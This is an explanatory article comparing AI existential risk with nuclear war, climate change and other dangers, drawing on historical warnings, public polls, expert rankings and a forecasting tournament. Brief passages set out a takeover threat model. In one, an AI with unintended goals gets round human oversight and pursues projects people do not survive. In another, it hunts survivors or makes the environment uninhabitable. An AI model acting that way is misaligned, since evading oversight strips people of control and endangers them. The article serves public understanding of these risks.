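# Concern about AI as an existential risk compared with nuclear weapons, climate change and other dangers

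## What is compared, and why

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners fear that advanced AI could end human life or permanently cripple it. By advanced AI they mean systems, including ones not yet built, that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. They usually explain this fear, and argue for action, by comparing AI with a familiar danger. Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison, but climate change, pandemics, damage to the ozone layer and genetic engineering also come up. Some of these comparisons concern the size of the danger and others concern the remedy, and much confusion in the debate comes from switching between the two.

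### Extinction and recoverable disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of an existential risk in 2013. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), reports that Bostrom's definition covers threats of the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second kind of catastrophe could leave people alive, for instance if civilisation fell and never recovered.

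An existential catastrophe must be permanent. Scholars use a looser term, global catastrophic risk, for disasters that do serious damage across the world, but they have not agreed on how much damage qualifies. Bostrom and Cirkovic proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, which meets the first threshold but not the second, and it came nowhere near ending the species. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, but ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks even such a war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. The survivors would face a horrible world, but they might rebuild.

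Part of Bostrom's definition is vague, because someone has to decide which futures are "desirable". Critics such as Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's own picture of a good future owes a lot to transhumanism, the wish to transform human beings through technology, which most people may not share. The comparisons with AI mostly concern extinction, which is the clearer part of the definition.

### Why AI might belong in this class

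The argument for including AI rests mainly on loss of control. If developers build a system that plans better than any person, can act on its own, and has somewhat different goals from the ones they intended, it might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get round it. It might then pursue a project that people do not survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of large-scale modification of the environment. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, drew on years of debate between believers and critics and concluded that the serious versions of the argument depend on a machine's indifference to people and reject the robot uprising seen in films. AI could also lead to catastrophe less directly, by making wars deadlier or by speeding up dangerous work in biology faster than governments can respond.

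Many leading researchers think such outcomes highly unlikely. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field, titled a June 2023 letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* Others complain that nobody has spelled out the steps. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI asked those who raise the alarm to be more specific about what they fear. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that the printing press, industrialisation and nuclear weapons all upset the world and that institutions eventually absorbed each of them, though he still allows that AI could have extreme outcomes. This history is good evidence that societies adapt to upheaval, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a case in which humanity died out.

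### From the hydrogen bomb to the one-sentence statement

The model for a scientists' warning of this kind is *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* of 9 July 1955. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed it, and it was Einstein's last public act. Russell had given a BBC talk called "Man's Peril" the previous December, and McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces the project to his wish for an authoritative scientific opinion on what a nuclear war would do. Three countries had nuclear weapons by then, and the United States and the Soviet Union had also demonstrated hydrogen bombs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' account, also titled *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*.

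The Russell–Einstein Manifesto distinguished catastrophe from extinction long before Bostrom defined the difference. It said the world might recover within a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, but it treated fallout as the greater danger. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, if it exploded near the ground or under water, would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would sink as dust over a far wider area than anyone had supposed. A war with many such bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

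The 1955 signatories reported that experts considered the worst results possible but not certain, and that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest. Nobody can say so simply that the best-informed people are the gloomiest about AI, because people with equally strong credentials disagree. Researchers now regard nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and harvests fail, as the most credible route from nuclear war to global catastrophe, though modelling teams dispute how bad it would be. The signatories were right that a large nuclear war threatened far more than the cities under the bombs, but they feared a different mechanism, and they took extinction more seriously than ÓhÉigeartaigh does.

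Warnings about thinking machines are slightly older. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected "the machines to take control" at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave a reason for concern in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He began with a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He argued that such a machine acts faster than its makers can understand what it is doing, so people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He concluded that they should make sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

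Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country.

The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that a machine clever enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that rival machines would come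 into conflict. This proposal resembles plans from the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control. But he began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was saying that it would probably happen before the end of the century. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good and said he would be surprised if machines passed human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. Good's missed date is a reason to distrust confident predictions of timing, but not much of a reason to dismiss the mechanism. Vinge's more lasting contribution was to argue that even governments in deadly fear of such machines would keep developing them, because a ban "merely assures that someone else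 will get them first".

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a warning much shorter than the manifesto. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence of 22 words. The signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of other signatories at more than 350. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers wanted a short text that would open up discussion and show how many experts were worried. Because it is so short, the statement contains no mechanism, probability or policy, whereas Russell and Einstein had at least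 offered a mechanism and a resolution urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

The sentence also omits climate change, although the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed it. Critics pointed this out the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely already begun. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason members of the public gave for rejecting the statement was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more.

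The Center's announcement gave no reason for omitting climate change. Several scholars put the direct risk of extinction from warming very low, though Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have hardly explored the worst cases. A low risk of extinction may not explain the omission, because ÓhÉigeartaigh also doubts that nuclear war or a natural pandemic would by itself wipe out humanity, and both are in the sentence. A few weeks earlier, in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Hinton had said that AI might prove "more urgent" than climate change. He said the remedy for climate change is at least obvious, since people can stop burning carbon, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do."

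The pairing with nuclear weapons has grown closer. In July 2026 Pugwash, the scientists' movement that grew out of the 1955 manifesto, helped to organise the *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) near Rome. The declaration launched there describes "an equally dangerous AI race" alongside the nuclear one. Much of the meeting dealt with a separate issue, the use of AI in nuclear command systems, where AI might help start a nuclear war.

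### Worry, probability and policy

"Equally dangerous" could mean several things. The Center for AI Safety's one-page *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes three different comparisons. It cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, which measures how worried people are. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the harm itself that goes beyond the sentence people had signed. It also quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, making a claim about which policies worked: he said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and that AI needed the same level of effort.

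Each requires a different kind of evidence. Surveys can measure worry. Researchers estimating the probability of an event that has never happened have little besides models and expert judgement, and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledges that the published figures contain some guesswork. To learn whether a policy worked, researchers have to look at what governments did and ask what would have happened otherwise.

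Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and on that basis put the chance of one hitting Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. This danger is small, and the policy of searching for these asteroids has gone well. Someone convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons would still not know whether a treaty could restrain it.

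### Seven conditions for transfer

A policy that worked against one danger will work against another only if the circumstances that helped it are present again. Seven of these circumstances matter most.

| Condition | Action is easier when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to harm | there are years to prepare | Wiener's driver sees the wall too late to stop the car |
| Whether harm shows before it is irreversible | early damage is visible and limited | Fallout from the Bikini test reached Japanese fishermen before anyone had fought a war with hydrogen bombs |
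| Whether a measurable quantity tracks the danger | all sides can read the same number | Climate scientists follow the level of carbon dioxide in the air |
| Number of producers | there are few | Three countries had nuclear weapons in 1955 |
| Whether outsiders can check compliance | a breach is hard to hide | A missile silo shows up in satellite photographs and a copied computer file does not |
| Cost of restraint and availability of substitutes | a cheap replacement exists | A factory can change its refrigerant more easily than a country can give up coal |
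| Who gains from restraint | those who hold back are better off for it | If only one side made hydrogen bombs in a war, the signatories of 1955 expected that side to win |

The conditions are linked. Russell and Einstein thought that abolishing hydrogen bombs would reduce the fear of surprise attack only "if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely". The benefit of restraint therefore depended on each side being able to check the other, and checking is easier when there are fewer producers.

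AI does not get a single mark on each row, either. Makrehchi likens it to nuclear technology because both can do irreversible harm on a global scale. But nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, he notes, while an AI model spreads easily once somebody releases its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Training is easier to restrict, according to the AI researcher David Krueger. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that computer chips are a key point of intervention, because without "giant piles of chips" and the energy to run them, nobody could keep up the present pace. If he is right, lessons from arms control might apply to training the largest models but not to copies already in circulation. Krueger also described the thinking inside the companies as "If we don't do it, somebody else will". Vinge made the same argument in 1993,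 and the signatories of the manifesto expected something similar of states at war.

The risk from AI is harder to measure. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, but no similar rule converts a number of chips or a test score into a chance of losing control of AI. But even a good count can mislead. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since its peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s, yet ÓhÉigeartaigh reports concern that the risk of nuclear war remains high, because relations between the nuclear powers have worsened and treaties have lapsed.

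Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether harm will become visible before it is irreversible. If dangerous systems first cause accidents that people can see and survive, governments can learn from them, as they have with most technologies. Wiener doubted that governments could count on such early warnings. His example was the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and does not know the spell to stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it.

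## How worried the public is about AI, nuclear war and climate change

The level of worry about AI in polls depends a lot on the question pollsters ask. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About a year earlier, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans chose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16 per cent chose AI, while 55 per cent chose nuclear war. Some people may have changed their minds between the surveys, but a person can also be concerned about AI and still think that nuclear war is more likely to end humanity.

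### Choosing from a list

In January 2022, YouGov (2022) gave 1,747 British adults a list of dangers and asked them to choose up to three as "the most likely to cause human extinction", a question it had also put to Britons in 2016. In the 2022 poll, 38 per cent chose nuclear war, 31 per cent climate change, 27 per cent a pandemic and 26 per cent a meteor strike. Only 5 per cent chose robots or AI, and 2 per cent chose an alien invasion.

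In a January 2022 YouGov survey, 43 per cent chose nuclear war and 42 per cent chose climate change. When YouGov repeated the question soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war rose to 61 per cent, while the figures for the other dangers hardly changed. AI rose from 7 per cent in that second survey to 17 per cent in the next, which came fifteen months later, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. YouGov (2023) found that AI was the only danger on the list to gain between those two surveys, but it was still behind nuclear war at 55 per cent and climate change at 38 per cent.

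Both jumps followed big news, so the answers depend partly on what people have read recently. But they also seem to reflect more lasting concern. Worry about nuclear war rose 18 points within weeks of the January survey, and more than a year later it had fallen by only six.

The American figures look much like the British ones. On 14–16 August 2025 YouGov put the same question to 1,128 adult citizens. Climate change came after nuclear war, with 34 per cent, followed by a pandemic with 26, an asteroid with 22 and AI with 16, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. Six weeks later, in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), AI had 12 per cent and had fallen behind both volcanoes and a religious apocalypse. That survey asked 1,101 citizens about the belief that some Christians will go straight to heaven when the world ends. Ten questions on God, the Bible and the end times came before the one on these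 dangers and may have influenced the answers. With about 1,100 people in each survey, chance alone could also produce a drop of about four points.

The September 2025 survey appears to be the latest American survey to include this question. If so, the series ends before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the September 2026 polls.

The August figures suggest that the limit of three answers only partly explains why more people did not choose AI. Some may have used all three on nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. But the percentages add up to 208, and a tenth of the sample answered "don't know", so those who did answer chose about 2.3 dangers each. Many of them could have added AI but did not.

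The question has a different weakness, which is that people can name the most likely cause of extinction without thinking extinction is likely. In 2023, only about one Briton in ten expected extinction within their lifetime. That share had not risen since the year before, although many more people were naming AI as the most likely cause. The list therefore shows how people rank the dangers but is a poor measure of how frightened they are.

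### Rating each danger separately

When YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens on 7–11 April 2023 how concerned they were about each danger separately, AI looked much closer to the others. Sixty-six per cent were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share were concerned about a world war doing so. The figure was 53 per cent for a pandemic, 52 per cent for climate change and 46 per cent for AI, which ranked fifth out of nine dangers.

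People who rate their concern about each danger don't have to give up one worry to express another, and one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. Alien invasion is the clearest example. In 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that one might wipe out humanity, but when Americans had to choose up to three likely causes in 2025, 2 per cent chose it. The 46 per cent who were concerned about AI therefore include people who would never put it near the top of a list.

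Naming a danger also seems to create some of the concern. Early in the survey, before any cause had come up, 43 per cent of people were concerned about the end of the human race in general. That was 23 points lower than the figure for nuclear weapons, though it should have been at least as high, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war also fears extinction in general. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific, easily pictured event seems more likely than the broader class of events that contains it. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy* may show a smaller version of the same effect. In that survey, 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below the usual result when the question names AI, although AI is a technology.

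However, the 46 per cent did not depend on how the questionnaire was designed, since a poll with a different design produced the same figure. In that larger poll of 20,810 adults, held earlier that month, people first read about a proposed pause in AI development and the "profound risks" that its supporters feared, which critics said might have alarmed them. For the April survey, the pollsters moved the question about the pause later, listed AI alongside eight other causes, and asked about concern only if the respondent had not called extinction by AI impossible.

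The percentages are higher still when pollsters ask about preparation. In Britain in 2023, 64 per cent wanted the government to draw up plans against threats from robots and AI, nearly four times as many as named AI among the most likely causes of extinction. But this question is easy to agree with. YouGov found in January 2022 that 72 per cent of Britons wanted preparations for the bees dying out, though just 16 per cent thought this a likely way for humanity to end.

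| Survey | What people did | AI (%) | Nuclear war or weapons (%) | Climate change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | Chose up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 5 | 38 | 31 |
| Britain, February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | The same | 7 | 61 | 41 |
| Britain, 2023 | The same | 17 | 55 | 38 |
| United States, August 2025 | The same | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| United States, September 2025 | The same | 12 | 51 | 35 |
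| United States, April 2023 | Said how concerned they were about each | 46 | 66 | 52 |
| Britain, 2023 | Said whether the government should plan for each | 64 | 88 | 82 |

Nuclear war ranks first, climate change second and AI third in every row, but the gaps between them vary. AI trails nuclear weapons by 20 points when Americans rate their concern and by 39 when they choose from a list. The two American surveys were two years apart, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the gap was already 38 points when Britons were asked the list question in 2023.

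Among young adults, the survey method can greatly affect how concern about AI compares with concern about nuclear war. In the 2023 ratings, 60 per cent of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age, so under-30s were almost equally concerned about the two dangers. On the 2025 list, 21 per cent of under-30s chose AI, 61 per cent chose nuclear war and 49 per cent chose climate change.

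### Questions about AI alone

Most of the striking headlines of autumn 2026 come from polls whose questions mentioned no other danger. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. An online poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico by the London firm Public First on 13–15 September, found a smaller majority, 63 per cent, who saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought this outcome "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same week, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

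YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April, found a much lower figure in spring, with 45 per cent concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race (18 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned). Warnings about rogue AI agents were widely reported between that survey and the autumn polls, and may well have raised the later figures. But the questions were also worded differently, in ways that would produce a gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

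Quinnipiac's question was about whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can agree that they could, and be concerned about it. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", which sounds more definite. CBS News's question was the easiest of the three to agree with, because a machine can harm people without threatening the species.

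The choice of answers a poll offers also affects its results. In YouGov's spring survey, 18 per cent said they were not sure, while 98 per cent of Quinnipiac's sample said whether or not they were concerned. If the undecided people in the YouGov survey had split in the same way as everybody else, the share concerned would have been about 54 per cent instead of 45, closing roughly a third of the gap to Quinnipiac's 73. This correction is rough, because people who are unsure may be less worried than those with a firm answer.

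The word "concerned" is ambiguous. People may take it to mean how bad something would be, or how much it troubles them given how likely they think it is. Someone who reads it the first way can be very concerned about something they hardly expect. Asking for a probability avoids part of this problem. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, had earlier asked Americans how likely they thought extinction from AI was by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was around 15 per cent, meaning half of respondents gave at least that figure. Because estimates vary this much, a pollster can correctly report both that a majority see some risk and that a minority think extinction is likely.

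(The median itself needs care. Few people have any practice in estimating such a thing, and 15 per cent by 2100 would be an enormous risk if the people who gave the number acted on it.)

It is also unclear which AI danger people have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked Americans what worried them more, 52 per cent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of those who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of a dictator or terrorist with powerful AI tools rather than a system that escapes control, which is the danger that most sets AI apart from older weapons.

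In the spring survey, YouGov also asked about fifteen other possible results of AI, showing each person ten of them at random. All fifteen worried more people than the end of the human race did. For example, 81 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 80 per cent about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 76 per cent about machines replacing human jobs and 72 per cent about the creation of harmful weapons. A poll with a single question about extinction cannot show that other possible results of AI worry more people.

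### What comes to mind without a list

A list of threats can prompt people to choose ones they would not have thought of themselves. Many Britons who chose AI in 2023 might not have mentioned it in answer to an open question. Rethink Priorities suggests that open questions may be better at capturing the threats people think of unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, used one when it asked Americans and Dutch people to write down what they thought were the top three possible causes of human extinction by 2100.

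Open-ended survey questions have their own bias, towards familiar dangers. Climate change has been in the news for decades, so respondents can name it without much thought, whereas someone who takes the danger from AI seriously may not recall it in the few seconds a survey allows. A low unprompted figure shows that a danger is not at the front of people's minds, but it is weaker evidence that they would dismiss the danger after thinking about it.

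In 2023, YouGov asked people in Britain what they first thought of when they thought about AI. For 17 per cent it was the technology's apocalyptic potential, and for 52 per cent it was everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. That year, 17 per cent also picked AI from the list of extinction threats, though they were not necessarily the same people.

### Worry and priority

People can worry about an issue without ranking it high among their political priorities, which researchers call its salience. For AI, the gap between worry and salience is very wide. The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues.

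A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two priorities. About 2 per cent thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. Since 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI that highly, most of them must have had other reasons, and jobs are an obvious candidate. A politician trying to win over the voters who care most about AI would not necessarily talk about extinction.

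Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. This is plausible, but the headline's "don't care" goes too far. A question that allows two answers has the same limits as a list of extinction threats, and a voter struggling with rent may name the cost of living and still care whether humanity survives. Timing probably matters too, because people who expect a catastrophe long after the next election have little reason to base their vote on it. In the American survey of April 2023, 51 per cent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18 per cent thought so about the next ten.

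It would help to know how the same voters ranked nuclear war. If few of them put it in their top two either, a low ranking would be normal for extreme dangers rather than specific to AI.

The annual fear survey by Chapman University in California comes closer to a comparison because it covers many fears, from corrupt officials to seasonal flu. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI fears entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. The fear of AI "harming the political process" came third, just behind another world war, and the fear of it "hurting the economy" came seventh. Marketplace also said that Americans were now more afraid of AI than of climate change.

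Neither of the two AI fears that ranked above climate change is about extinction. Americans ranked AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships slightly below climate change, so choosing either of those items would have supported the opposite headline.

Two AI fears entered Chapman University's top ten in 2026, but this is not good evidence of a sudden change of mood. Both seem to be new questions, and Chapman might have found them just as high in 2025 if it had asked. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) had another world war at 55.3 per cent and Russia using nuclear weapons at 53.7 per cent, with no AI fear in the top ten. Chapman's alphabetical version of that list has only one entry under artificial intelligence, about replacing people in the workforce. At 49.2 per cent, it was already ahead of climate change affecting the place where the respondent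 lives, at 41.5 per cent. The fear about work was still outside the top ten in 2026.

The researchers collected the 2026 answers in the spring, so the survey also missed whatever effect the summer's news had.

### Britain, America and elsewhere

Nearly all the figures so far come from the United States and Britain, where people seem to be unusually gloomy about AI. The polling firm Mandate questioned nearly 14,000 people in those two countries and seven other European ones. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, half of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said that AI was already having negative effects on society, against 35 per cent in continental Europe. In Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent of people gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

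The article calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue". This fits the American figures, in which few voters rank AI highly but those who care about it care a great deal.

King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over, in which 41 per cent said they were afraid of AI and 24 per cent thought it positive for humanity. *What does the public think about AI*, the research centre GovAI's review of earlier polls, found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain or the United States.

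None of these questions is about extinction, and people can think AI is harmful to society without fearing that it will wipe out humanity. But the answers are a reason not to assume that the American numbers hold worldwide. In India or China, a survey using YouGov's list might put AI even further behind nuclear war. It might also put AI closer, since people who expect a technology to do great things may be readier to believe that it could do terrible ones. In the 2023 American survey, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were worried about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them.

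### Has worry risen?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about AI ending the human race, and the share who are concerned has fallen and risen again. It was 46 per cent in April 2023, then 36 per cent around the start of December 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. In spring 2026 it was 45 per cent. Comparing only the last two surveys would suggest a sharp rise in alarm, although concern was about the same in 2026 as it had been three years earlier.

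By autumn 2026, concern appears to have risen among at least part of the population. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 61 per cent, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. Unless concern fell among moderates, it must have grown in the country as a whole. About half of Americans are also more concerned than excited about AI in general, and McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found concern rising among young adults.

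Other attitudes moved less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is not directly comparable with the 61 per cent who thought AI a threat to humanity's future in a 2023 poll that the Center for AI Safety cited, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

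Worry about AI has probably risen. The rise is clear in Britain between 2016 and 2023 and among American liberals since 2023. But polls about AI alone cannot show that it has overtaken nuclear war, because they did not measure concern about nuclear war, which may also have risen. Whenever YouGov asked about both as causes of extinction, nuclear war led by at least 20 points.

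## How experts rate AI against other dangers

In October 2026 the insurer AXA reported that risk experts had ranked AI above climate change for the first time in the thirteen years of its annual survey. For its *Future Risks Report* (2026), 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries ranked 20 dangers by their potential impact on society. The experts ranked AI and big data, which AXA counts as a single risk, first. Among the public, AI and big data rose from seventh place to second, but climate change stayed first in every age group.

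AXA asked about effects on society over the next five to ten years, so its results don't show that experts now think AI is the greater threat to human survival. A technology can transform a society without killing anyone. Other people, mainly forecasters, AI researchers and a few philosophers, have estimated the chance of extinction, and the highest published figures are thousands of times the lowest.

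### Rankings by insurers and leaders

The experts in AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) were insurance specialists from the company and its professional networks, and AXA probably recruited similarly in 2026. Insurers think about what will disrupt their customers and lead to claims, and the rest of the experts' top ten in Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) fits this. Geopolitical instability, cyber risks and energy came after AI and climate change, financial stability and the wider economy were further down, and pandemics were not on the list.

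AI had ranked fourth a year earlier. Of the experts who ranked it among their top risks in 2026, 54 per cent thought it was emerging rapidly and only 9 per cent thought public authorities were well prepared. The share who thought authorities were well prepared was only slightly higher for climate change, at 13 per cent.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, got a different ranking when it surveyed 1,302 people from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society in August and September 2025. They rated the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems were the top three risks on the ten-year list.

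The Forum suggests that respondents either thought harm from AI was distant or counted it under other headings, such as armed conflict and misinformation. If they counted it elsewhere, AI's 30th place understates their concern. An average can also hide a worried minority. When the Forum asked people to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, with only 4 per cent, or about fifty people, choosing it.

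Neither AXA nor the World Economic Forum asked about extinction. The Forum defines a global risk as something that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so a deep recession would qualify. In its press release, the Forum links AI's rise between the two lists to anxiety about labour markets, societies and security.

The United Nations also surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its 2026 risk report. Concern about AI had risen sharply, but respondents still considered inaction on climate change the most important of 28 risks. AXA's headline therefore holds for its own experts but not for the other two groups of leaders and specialists.

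### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A ranking does not show whether the top danger is likely. To get probabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within about two years.

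Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

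A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecasts for the period to 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters (%) | Catastrophe, experts (%) | Extinction, superforecasters (%) | Extinction, experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13 | 12 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.55 |
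| All causes | 9 | 20 | 1 | 6 |

Superforecasters thought AI just over half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. They evidently believed that a disaster caused by AI would be much harder to survive, since their extinction figure was about 18 per cent of their catastrophe figure for AI and about 2 per cent for nuclear weapons. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but the gap is too wide for the method to explain.

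One reason, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, is that people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, but an AI system might deliberately hunt down survivors. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the institute to summarise the teams' arguments, reports that some forecasters doubted this because an AI would have little reason to go to the effort of killing millions of people in remote places. Others answered that it would not need to hunt anyone if it used up resources that people need or made the environment uninhabitable.

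The superforecasters' medians for natural and engineered pandemics add up to 1.8 per cent for a catastrophe and 0.012 per cent for extinction, both lower than their figures for AI and nuclear weapons. The organisers collected the pandemic estimates in a separate survey afterwards because their funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous information.

The experts' figures need more careful interpretation. About thirty AI specialists supplied the numbers for AI and the nuclear specialists supplied those for nuclear weapons, so comparing the two rows also means comparing two groups of people. The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Many of the movement's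 members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half the experts dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI himself, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier to do when no result will show they were wrong. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

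### What happened to the forecasts

The organisers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given them 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

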